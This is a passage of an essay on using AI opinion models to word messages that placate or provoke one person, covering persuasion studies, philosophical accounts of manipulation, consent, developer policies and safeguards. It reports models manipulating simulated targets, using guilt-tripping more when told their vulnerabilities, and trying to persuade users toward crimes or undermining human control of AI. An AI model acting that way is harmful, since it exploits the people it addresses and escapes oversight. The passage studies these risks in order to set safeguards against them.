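AI also persuades opponents better than one might expect. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader. The officer who wants to placate Hart may therefore gain more from a well-argued case than from a profile of her.

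An email would lose much of that advantage, though. The 2025 study found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, and the AI beat human experts by supplying far more information than they could type. Hart can also stop reading after the second line, whereas the study's participants were paid for their time and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

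She is also likely to be harder to persuade than the average participant. The AI's advantage over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and a councillor may know a great deal about Mill Street. She also has a public record to defend and voters to answer to. The officer needs her vote, and she might vote against the plan even after her private opinion has softened.

An average gain of 0.43 points from personalisation could mean that everyone moves by an extra 0.43 points, or that one person in ten moves by an extra 8 points and the other nine move by 0.41 points less. The second case would be valuable to a sender who could identify the one person in ten, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two cases because each participant had only one version of a given conversation.

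None of these experiments gave the AI years of a person's messages or a record of how they had reacted to earlier proposals. An opinion model built from these might add more to persuasion than the profiles did. But the chatbots in the 2025 study had each person's own explanation of their view on the exact issue. That kind of information has helped most in predicting individual reactions, yet tailoring to it still added less than a point.

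The experiments also measured how far people moved towards a position, and none tried to provoke anyone. The closest evidence comes from Hackenburg and Margetts' study, where mismatched messages had about half the effect of generic ones. This suggests a profile may be more useful for choosing arguments that will fail with someone than for improving on a good general argument. A sender who wants a rival's plan to fail could use a profile this way. But even the mismatched messages left people slightly more in favour than the control group, so a badly matched argument is not enough to turn a reader against a proposal.

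## When tailored wording becomes manipulation

An officer who words an email to mislead Councillor Hart has tried to manipulate her even if the email fails, so the small measured gains from personalisation don't settle whether the practice is wrong. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. But they disagree about which influences in between count as manipulation, and when and why manipulation is wrong (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

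### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They argue that online manipulation works by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. An opinion model might help a sender do this. Suppose the model shows that Hart rarely reads past the second paragraph of an email, and the officer therefore puts the Bridge Road diversion in the fifth. Hart knows that the officer wants her support, but not that the officer arranged the email around her reading habit.

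In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can also be open. In one case Klenk discusses, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps offering drinks and praising drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. The recovering alcoholic relapses and loses the promotion. This looks like manipulation although nothing is hidden. Those who hold that manipulation must be hidden can answer that this is cruel temptation, a different wrong. Klenk also objects that, on their view, a car buyer who sees through a salesman's flattery was never manipulated, so whether the salesman manipulates depends on how alert the buyer is.

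A second account describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view and argues against it. Wording rarely bypasses reason, because the target has to read and understand it. Subverting reason means engaging it in a way that keeps it from working properly. In one of Gorin's examples, a 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor has already decided not to provide. Instead of telling her so, the doctor says that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, when he could have said just as truthfully that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. Like a sender with an opinion model, the doctor used knowledge of one person to choose between equivalent descriptions.

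In Gorin's counterexample, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but they have to leave the country before telling the lie. If you later read about the plan in their journal, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you, even though your reasoning worked perfectly throughout.

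*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. This definition covers loaded words, true statements that distract and the omission of relevant facts. It also covers provocation, as in an example where Mary has to cancel a picnic and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only disappointment would be fitting.

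Gorin's counterexample to this account is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues well for them, so that she can win and then cut emissions in ways most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies are right and people vote for her because of them, she seems to have manipulated her voters. Noggle could reply that she kept a relevant fact from them, which is what she cared about most. Nagging is harder for Noggle's account to explain, because a teenager can nag a parent into buying a phone without causing any false belief or unfitting emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Noggle's later answer, that the parent makes a different mistake by giving in against their better judgement.

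Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain reaction and disregards whether the method shows the target any reasons for reacting that way. This covers a great deal, including much of what parents say to small children. Klenk accepts that result because the account doesn't make manipulation wrong by definition.

### Five hard cases

In each of the following cases, someone chooses words by predicting one person's reaction, and every statement they make is true.

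- A diplomat writes "adjustment" instead of "concession" because the other country's foreign minister has walked out over that word before. The terms on offer are the same.
- A lawyer opens with the exact text of a statute because the judge's past rulings rest on arguments of that kind. The lawyer privately thinks the argument is bad.
- A mediator retells a rent dispute in terms that neither side will resent. Both sides know what the settlement contains.
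- An employer predicts that one warehouse worker will organise her colleagues against a new rota. The notice to all staff opens with the school-hours shifts she has asked for and mentions the loss of weekend pay near the end.
- An abuser knows that his partner shouts whenever he brings up her late brother. He does it in front of friends so that she will seem unstable.

The table applies the definitions to these cases.

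| Case | Hidden influence | Subverting reason | Falling short of ideals | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | No, ministers expect it | No | No | Only if the diplomat doesn't care whether the minister sees the reasons to agree |
| Lawyer | No, judges expect it | No | Yes | Probably |
| Mediator | Only if the parties don't know that mediators do this | No | No | No, if the mediator wants them to see the reasons to settle |
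| Employer | Yes | If she misses the pay cut | If she misses the pay cut | Yes |
| Abuser | Not if she knows what he is doing | Yes | Only if her anger is unfitting | Yes |

The diplomat is the easiest to defend, because dropping an offensive word may help the minister think about the terms. Dropping the word is harder to defend if it makes a claim. A diplomat who writes "administered territory" instead of "occupied territory" avoids offending the minister by leaving out an accusation.

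Noggle's account judges influence by the influencer's own ideals, so the lawyer, who doesn't believe the argument, is manipulating the judge. A colleague who believed it could file the same document without manipulating anyone. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) assumes that lawyers manipulate courts and could hardly do their job well otherwise. But the judge knows the lawyer's role and will hear from the other side. If this is manipulation, it resembles trickery in a game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong.

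The employer's case is harder to judge if the notice states the pay cut in its second sentence. The worker then has all the facts about the rota, but she still doesn't know that the employer worded the notice with her in mind. If she knew, she could infer that management expects her to object and thinks others would follow her. Even the fuller notice could therefore count as manipulative under Noggle's account, because it withholds something relevant to her decision whether to organise.

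Two of the accounts have trouble with the abuser's case. His partner may know exactly what he is doing, so the influence isn't hidden. Her anger may also be a fitting response to his cruelty, so Noggle would have to find the fault elsewhere, perhaps in her shouting when she would rather stay calm, or in the false impression her friends form of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Whether or not that is always true, what the abuser does is seriously wrong, even if it isn't clear that it counts as manipulation.

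### Does using an opinion model wrong the target?

Because the definitions conflict, it is more useful to ask which features of the practice could wrong someone. One argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The sender chooses the wording for its effect on the target and not for its accuracy.
2. The target does not know this.
3. The target cannot do the same in return.
4. So the target's response is not fully their own.

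If it is wrong to interfere with someone's response in this way without a good reason, the sender has wronged the target. Defenders of the practice can reply that considerate people always tailor what they say, or that the content is true and the target still judges it.

#### Choosing words for their effect

Considerate people choose words for their effect. Cohen imagines a parent who is late for work because a small daughter won't get dressed. In a text to a colleague who easily feels disrespected, the parent slightly exaggerates the cause of the delay. Cohen counts this as manipulation but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because it eases so much of social life.

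The message spares the colleague's feelings, but it also exaggerates. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a language model may adapt its tone and level of detail to each user. Facts, however, must stay the same for everyone, and topics that involve people's values need safeguards. Choosing what to emphasize in a dispute involves values, so it needs those safeguards too. Gârbacea is discussing assistants that serve the reader, so a sender who wants something from the reader has less excuse for exceeding these limits.

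Some framing is unavoidable, since every email has to open with something, but that doesn't justify a manipulative opening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

The reply that the content is true is also inadequate, since the doctor's figures were true and still misled the patient about how much the treatment offered her. But the officer could choose wording for its effect without neglecting accuracy, by rejecting every draft that hides the diversion and then sending the calmest of the rest. If the officer simply sends the draft with the lowest predicted opposition, the forecast determines what Hart learns, and never having worked out why that draft scored best is no defence. The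 philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming at a result and being reckless about how they get it.

#### What the target doesn't know

People know that others choose their words with care. Hart expects the officer to be polite and to make the best case for the closure, but she probably doesn't expect the officer to test a hundred drafts on a simulation of her. If she knew, she could ask what the other drafts said, or reread the email for what it leaves out. So the premise usually holds for opinion models, though it fails for much ordinary tact.

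Being able to judge true content doesn't make up for the target's ignorance here. Hart may take the opening line about shopkeepers to mean that the officer cares most about the shops, when the officer chose it because of her speeches.

Telling her that the wording is tailored would end the secrecy, but the wording might still influence her, since tailoring worked in Rahman and colleagues' experiment even though people noticed it. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who keeps seeing baby advertisements online as she nears 30. She understands how they work and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

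#### Whether the target can do the same

Tact between friends is usually mutual, since each knows what upsets the other, but an opinion model can give one side an advantage. Hart could in principle build a model of the officer from old emails, but she would first need a reason to think of it.

This inequality doesn't make her response less her own. Doctors and teachers often know far more about the people they advise than those people know about them, but can still persuade them honestly. If Hart did build a model of the officer, each could then manipulate the other.

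The sender may also be the weaker party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's observation that people sometimes recommend manipulation to those who cannot act openly to achieve their ends. Baldeo's son needed his mother's permission to go to the coffee shop, and a tenant may need a landlord's agreement to a repair. Many people would judge the son or the tenant less harshly for manipulation than an employer who manipulated a worker. The imbalance of power therefore affects how serious the wrong is, but the argument is nearly as strong without this premise.

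#### Whose response it is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation does not take away a person's autonomy, because the manipulator typically relies on the target to make a choice, and the target does. One reply is that people with a false picture of their options are less able to pursue their own ends, even though they are still choosing.

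Suppose Hart votes for the closure. If she knows about the diversion, she has made up her own mind, even though software picked the opening line. If she never learns of it, she has approved a different plan from the one the council will carry out. All three premises could be true in both cases, but the conclusion that her response isn't fully her own is convincing only in the second. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the wording hides something relevant, exploits a weakness or stirs up an emotion that doesn't fit the facts.

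It also matters whether the wrong lies in the effect on Hart or in how the officer treats her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, personalisation moved people by less than half a point out of 100. If manipulation is wrong because it reduces people's control over their own decisions, an effect that small makes it a small wrong. But Gorin quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If that is why manipulation is wrong, the officer wrongs Hart by trying, however little the attempt achieves. This view better explains why someone who discovers a failed attempt may still feel insulted.

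### Whether placating and provoking are equally wrong

Noggle's test applies to placating and provoking in the same way, since a person can be too calm as well as too angry. If the diversion would send lorries past a school, an email that keeps Hart relaxed about it produces an unfitting emotion. If a campaigner angers her by describing the lorries accurately, her anger is fitting, even if the campaigner knew which details would anger her most.

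In practice, provoking someone is usually worse than placating them. A provoker typically wants the target to look unreasonable or fall out with someone, and this harm adds to the wrong. A placater may want something that is also good for the target, and can often explain the choice of words openly. The mediator could tell both parties, "I described it this way so that you would keep talking," but the abuser could hardly give his partner an explanation she would accept.

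Placating someone is harder for them to notice than provoking them, because a person who feels content has less reason to ask why than one who is suddenly furious. Talking a worker out of a justified complaint about a dangerous machine is worse than goading her into swearing at a meeting, because she could lose a hand in the machine.

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) that a prediction that helps a therapist avoid shaming a patient could also help an online platform choose the message that exploits the patient most effectively. They conclude that a more accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous, depending on who holds it.

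### Whether consent to being modelled covers this use

Agreeing to let someone process your data is different from agreeing to let them model or simulate you. Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate this with Diego, an invented patient whose clinic builds a model of him from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. His care team tests interventions on the model before trying them on him. Diego might have consented to the clinic's use of his records without realising that it would use them to simulate him. A person modelled by a shadow twin has not consented even to the use of their data.

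Baldeo built the model herself, so her consent went further than Diego's, but she didn't build it to help her son get her permission. Her later approval isn't consent, and she might have felt differently if he had asked to do something dangerous. Consent to being modelled for one purpose therefore doesn't cover using the model against one's objections.

Narrower consent could cover some uses. A manager who tells her staff to give her bad news in the morning, starting with the figures, has agreed to a kind of placating, but not to their leaving out the worst figure. A witness preparing for a hostile cross-examination might ask a colleague to find the questions most likely to make him lose his temper. The manager and the witness both know what their colleagues are doing and can tell them to stop.

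Manipulation can also invalidate consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient who agrees because of manipulation has not validly consented. The same problem would arise if an employer used a model of a worker's views to word a request for the worker's permission to keep that model.

### Harm to other people

#### Agreement that misreports what people think

Suppose the officer writes separately to five councillors about Mill Street, and each email leaves out whatever its reader would object to. The committee then approves the closure five to none. Each councillor may take the others' silence to mean they saw no problem, and a later committee may cite the unanimous vote as proof of broad support. The minutes contain no lies, but they give a false picture of what the five would think if they knew the whole plan.

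An organisation may also stop asking people what they think. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that decision-makers could rely on a simulated community's acceptance of a policy instead of consulting the real community, especially if it would be slower or more resistant. In Diego's case, the therapist might start to see his disagreement as a symptom the model had predicted rather than a reason to correct the model.

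Placating someone can also distort later models of that person's views, because their mild reply may become training data and make them seem to agree more than they do. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a similar effect with Maya, an invented team leader whose digital twin writes messages for her and softens objections she would have stated directly. Her colleagues come to see her as more agreeable, and the softened messages become data for the next version of the twin.

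#### Quarrels that would not have arisen

Provoking someone into a quarrel also harms the person they quarrel with. In Noggle's example, Mary could lose Peter's friendship over a picnic she had to cancel. After the FBI's anonymous letter, Cleaver expelled three of the Black Panthers' representatives, who had no part in the exchange.

Provocation can also damage trust between people who were never targets. Once members of a group know that someone has been planting grievances, they may dismiss a real complaint as another fake. The Panthers had reason to do so, and Kathleen Cleaver's testimony about not knowing whom to believe suggests the letters damaged trust in this way.

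#### People who stop stating their views

A councillor has a reason to say less in public if anything she says can help someone placate or provoke her. Li and colleagues found that people's own explanations of their views help a model predict their responses, so the statements most useful to voters are also the most useful to a sender. If she withholds her reasons, she is harder to model, but voters also find it harder to hold her to account.

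There is no direct evidence that people are withholding their views for fear of being modelled. Gârbacea cites a related finding that extensive use of language models was followed by a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, but that concerns AI's influence on what people write, not fear of being modelled. Politicians have always had opponents who study their speeches, and they still need to take positions to win votes. Private people have less to gain from speaking. The neighbour who has complained to the residents' committee for ten years might stop writing if he learned that the secretary was using his letters to model his views.

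Others may stop believing people who do state their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worry that critics can use the charge of manipulation to dismiss choices they consider irrational, especially those of ordinary people. If Hart comes to support the closure after reading all the facts, Bridge Road residents who know about the officer's software could say that it made the decision for her, and she would have no easy way to prove them wrong.

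## Technical and procedural safeguards

Hart could answer that charge more easily if a record showed what the officer had asked the software to do and what she knew when she voted. Such a record is one of several safeguards that apply to the opinion model, the AI system that drafts the message, the target's reading of that message, or the procedure for reaching the decision.

### Controls on the opinion model

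Bonagiri and colleagues propose requirements for high-risk digital twins. A twin is high-risk if, for example, an institution uses it to model someone else, it can shape a person's beliefs or choices, or the person has not meaningfully consented. Almost any opinion model that a sender uses to placate or provoke someone would qualify. They also argue that controls should apply to any model that can influence someone, whether or not it is accurate. The table lists six of their requirements and the gaps they leave.

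| Requirement | What it would do | What a sender could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Layered consent | Ask separately for permission to collect data, model the person, simulate reactions, intervene and share results | Describe the purpose vaguely, or never ask |
| Purpose limits | Stop a model built for one use from serving another | Present persuasion as part of the approved use |
| Audit logs | Record the data, instructions, model version and human approvals | Work outside the logged system |
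| Contestation | Let the person dispute a prediction or a use | Keep the model secret |
| Retirement | Let the person shut down an outdated or unwanted model | Keep the data and build another |
| Independent review | Have outsiders examine risky institutional uses | Call the use routine administration |

Layered consent would have let Baldeo allow her son to ask her chatbot for advice but not for help in persuading her. That choice would be hard to enforce, because a teenager who asks whether his mother would let him go to Chicago may want advice or may want help persuading her.

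An audit log of the officer's work would show the instruction to find the draft with the lowest predicted opposition, and perhaps the drafts the officer rejected. If somebody read the log, it would deter concealment by making discovery more likely. In the earlier example, concealment is worthwhile only while the chance of discovery is below 25%, so raising that chance from 10% to 30% would remove the incentive.

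Bonagiri and colleagues want people to be able to open a dispute over a model by saying "This does not represent me", without proving in technical terms that it is wrong. But a target who corrects a model's mistakes also makes its predictions about them more accurate, so the right to stop a sender from using the model matters more here than the right to correct it. Independent review would fill a gap in research ethics, because a clinic or employer may not consider simulating someone's reactions to be research and so may never ask for ethical approval.

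Bonagiri and colleagues did not test any of these controls. Park and colleagues proposed a narrower control for the models they built from interviews. Under it, anyone could see combined answers to fixed tasks, but only researchers who passed a review could put new questions to individual models. This would keep a stranger from trying out wordings on one participant's model, but not from building another model from that participant's social media posts.

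The largest gap in these safeguards is shadow twins, which third parties build without the person's knowledge. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards inside products are insufficient when third parties can build models from existing data about people. The committee secretary needs only a folder of letters and a chatbot to model the neighbour, who can't contest a model he has never heard of. Controls on the model therefore protect people mainly from organisations that intend to comply with them.

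### Developers' usage policies

The secretary's chatbot usually belongs to a company that sets rules for its use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and shorter.

| Company | Manipulation | Profiling individuals | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
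| OpenAI | Bans manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities | Bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling | Bans campaigning and lobbying |
| Anthropic | Bans products that use manipulative techniques to distort behaviour by impairing decisions | Bans some profiles and dossiers, such as those meant to harass or harm the person | Bans deception, fake identities and hidden sponsorship |
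| Google | No general ban, but bans deception, harassment and bullying | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |

OpenAI's rules come closest to covering the whole practice. Read literally, the ban on profiling would forbid the officer's model of Hart even if the officer never used it to mislead her. It might also forbid a mediator from asking how a nervous client is likely to react to a letter, though OpenAI seems unlikely to want to punish that.

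OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may not create individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one, or decide which voter should receive which message. But they may get help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver. These rules would stop a party from writing 10,000 tailored emails. One email to a councillor about a street closure is not campaigning under this definition. A traders' association that sent it might be lobbying, but the article doesn't define that term.

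Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on voter targeting. Its 2025 update prohibited uses that involve "voter and campaign targeting". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The new version concentrates on deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use its Claude models to run fake accounts and news sites. The new rules would forbid forged letters like those the FBI sent to the Black Panthers, and they forbid hiding who is behind a message meant to influence an official. The rule against hiding the source would not stop the council officer, who signs the email.

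All three companies ban harassment, so their policies are stricter on crude provocation than on placating. A request for insults that will make a neighbour lose his temper is recognisably abusive, unlike a request for a polite sentence that happens to recall an old quarrel.

Rules also depend on detection. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. The figure covers only election violations that the analysis recognised, so it doesn't measure how many people asked for help in quieting an opponent. A sender can also avoid company monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer.

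### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for this capability if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would likely result.

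OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and the company rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and other measures. Anthropic's October 2024 framework set no threshold for persuasion because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

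Google's first results show how hard such a threshold is to apply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) says Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that it manipulated people more effectively. It also points out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test had too few data points to establish whether this increase was real, so the lack of evidence gave little reassurance.

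A more precise test would still not protect Hart, because these thresholds apply only to severe harm. An AI system that helps thousands of officers each win over one councillor may never cause harm that a company would class as severe.

### Whether models refuse to manipulate

A model can also refuse a manipulative request. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PersuSafety, a set of 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Eight language models each played a persuader, and another model, usually GPT-4o, played the target for up to 15 turns. Human annotators judged whether the persuader had refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while the small open-weight model Mistral-7B accepted most of them.

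Models that refused more often did not behave better in the tasks they accepted. Liu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself used the tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. This comparison has two weaknesses. The models accepted different tasks, so their scores come from different conversations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging its own conversations as well as those of other models, although human checks found its judgements 92.6% accurate.

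In the most relevant experiment, the researchers told the persuading model about its target's vulnerabilities, such as a strong need for approval or a fear of conflict, in some conversations but not in others. The target had the same vulnerabilities in both cases. The table gives some of the scores for the ethically neutral tasks.

| Model and tactic | Vulnerabilities unknown | Vulnerabilities known |
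|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

Nobody asked for anything unethical in these tasks. The models became more manipulative because they had a description of the target's weak points, which an opinion model can supply. An officer who gives a chatbot a candid profile of Hart and asks only for a persuasive email might get a more manipulative draft than they wanted. The targets were simulated people with exaggerated personalities, so the size of the effect on real requests is unknown.

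Pressure may also make tasks with no stated conflict of interest riskier. When Liu and colleagues added a deadline, a penalty for failure or competing demands to these neutral tasks, GPT-4o's average score across all the tactics rose from 0.24 to 0.29, which is still low.

#### Tests of extreme persuasion

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models would try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeeded. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, has 600 topics in six groups, from harmless opinions to terrorism and other serious crimes. One model tries to change the view of a simulated user, and an evaluator model decides whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The researchers found a loophole in safety training. Models almost always refused a direct request for help with a crime, but many would try to persuade somebody else to commit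 it.

Some developers have since narrowed the loophole. In their February 2026 follow-up, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attempt rate was about 90% with brief reasoning and about 25% with long reasoning. The length of reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. These numbers may not describe current models, because all three companies have since released newer ones and the rates had already varied widely between Gemini versions.

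Low rates on extreme topics are also weak evidence of how models handle ordinary disputes. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests involving conspiracy theories or arguments for undermining human control of AI. On harmless topics, such as whether cake is better than pie, models in the original study readily argued the side they were given. The closure of Mill Street is closer to these harmless topics. Because the test classifies requests by what the user wants somebody to believe, it would count a request to mislead Hart about a reasonable traffic plan as benign.

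Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* suggests that models do worse when a harmful project takes place over several turns. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of separate election-related requests, some harmful and some legitimate. In simulated influence operations lasting several turns, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of turns may not explain the whole drop.

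#### Why a request to reword a letter looks harmless

A mediator, a worried tenant and an employer hiding a pay cut may all use the same words to ask a model to make a letter less likely to upset its reader. Whether the result is manipulative depends on facts the model often doesn't have, such as what an earlier draft included, what the reader already knows and what the sender will do with the reader's agreement. If the sender builds a profile of the reader in one conversation and asks for the letter in another, the second conversation contains no sign of the first.

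Refusing all suspicious requests would mostly hurt honest users. Suppose one rewording request in 1,000 is manipulative, and a filter stops 90% of manipulative requests and 5% of honest ones. It would stop about 51 of every 1,000 requests, and only about 2% of those would be manipulative. Any filter has this problem when its target is rare and closely resembles something common.

A filter that searches for manipulative language can also miss manipulation that doesn't rely on such language. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots with a hidden aim moved people towards harmful choices nearly as well as chatbots that also used explicit psychological tactics. The officer's calmest and fairest-sounding draft could be the one that omits the diversion.

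An AI system could instead help with the tone while making sure that facts aren't lost. For example, it could soften the officer's email and point out that the new draft no longer mentions Bridge Road. The system needs the full plan to do this, so an officer can defeat the safeguard by withholding it. This approach would probably protect targets in everyday disputes better than refusal would, but none of these refusal tests measured whether models take it.

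### Warning the target

The target can be warned that somebody chose the wording for them personally, but experiments give little support to such warnings. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report this result for political adverts matched to people's personalities. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, tailoring also worked on people who noticed it, though the chatbot that read heart rates lost most of its advantage after disclosure, perhaps because participants had tired.

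Labeling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

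A warning may fail because it gives the reader nothing to act on. If Hart learns that the officer tailored the email, she still doesn't know about the diversion. She may also reasonably judge that a good argument is good whoever chose it. Constant warnings might also make people distrust honest messages that someone simply wrote with care.

Training people to recognise tailoring has produced better results, though on a narrower measure. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021), participants filled in a short questionnaire about one of their own personality traits. In two experiments with 828 people, this raised their accuracy at identifying adverts aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points. Reading a description of the trait did not help, so the benefit seems to have come from people thinking about themselves. The experiments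 measured recognition, not persuasion, and someone who recognises a tailored advert may still buy the product.

The warning also has to come from someone who knows the message was targeted. A platform that sells targeted adverts has that knowledge, but only the officer knows how a private email was written.

### Restating the message and reversing it

Hart could ask her own AI assistant to restate the email in neutral terms before she reads it. A useful restatement would cover what the officer proposes, what Hart has to decide, who gains and loses, and what the email leaves unclear. If the officer promises to "manage traffic", the assistant could note that the email doesn't specify where the traffic will go.

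In the formula for the sender's expected gain, *r* × *s* × *m*ₙ, the restatement reduces *s*, which is how much wording affects the target. If the assistant turned every draft with the same facts into the same plain summary, *s* would fall to zero, and the officer would gain nothing from an accurate model or from a hundred drafts. This works without detecting manipulation, and it works equally well against provocation, since a summary can leave out the phrase meant to enrage her.

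Omissions are harder to deal with. If two drafts include different facts, their summaries will differ too, and the officer can choose the draft whose summary Hart will like best. The assistant can ask about a missing fact only if it knows that kind of fact is likely to matter. "Neutral" wording also involves choices, such as whether to open with the shops, which favours the closure, or with the diversion, which favours its opponents.

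The assistant should probably know as little as possible about Hart's opinions for this task. If it has read all her speeches, it has a model of her opinions and may soften whatever it predicts she will dislike. A summary can also remove something she needs. She can learn something about the officer from an insult he or she uses, and an accurate word such as "occupied" may be the whole point of a diplomatic letter. There appears to be no published experiment on whether restating a tailored message for its target removes the effect of the tailoring, so the case for restating rests on reasoning.

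There is firmer evidence for comparing opposite framings. In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) studied equivalence framing, the kind used in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. He found that framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people saw competing descriptions or talked with others who had read a different one. Someone who sees "200 people saved" beside "400 people die" can work out that the programmes are the same.

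Hart's assistant could rewrite the email as an opponent of the closure would. If she favours the plan after reading one version and rejects it after reading the other, she learns that her view depends on the wording and can look for the consideration that is changing it. This works even if she doesn't suspect that the officer used a model of her views. But a rewrite based only on the email will share its omissions, so a resident of Bridge Road would write a better opposing version than a chatbot. Two opposite framings can also give a weak argument the same prominence as a strong one. And a busy councillor is unlikely to read two versions of every email, so she would have to save the exercise for important decisions.

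### Wording set by a neutral body

A group can also leave the choice of wording to people with no stake in the result. For example, the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees UK elections and referendums, twice tested the question for the 2016 referendum on European Union membership.

| Version | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 bill | Do you think that the United Kingdom should be a member of the European Union? | Yes / No |
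| Government's 2015 bill | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union? | Yes / No |
| 2016 ballot paper | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union? | Remain a member of the European Union / Leave the European Union |

A backbench MP proposed the 2013 question in a bill that never became law. When the Commission tested the question on members of the public, it found that some didn't know the country was already a member and could think the question was about joining. The word "remain" solved this problem, and the government used it in its own bill two years later.

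The Commission then tested the government's version on voters and asked campaigners, academics and plain-language experts for their opinions. Voters understood the question, but some people thought it was unbalanced. It mentioned only remaining, and it gave that side the answer "Yes". In September 2015 the Commission recommended naming both options in the question and dropping "Yes" and "No". The government accepted the change.

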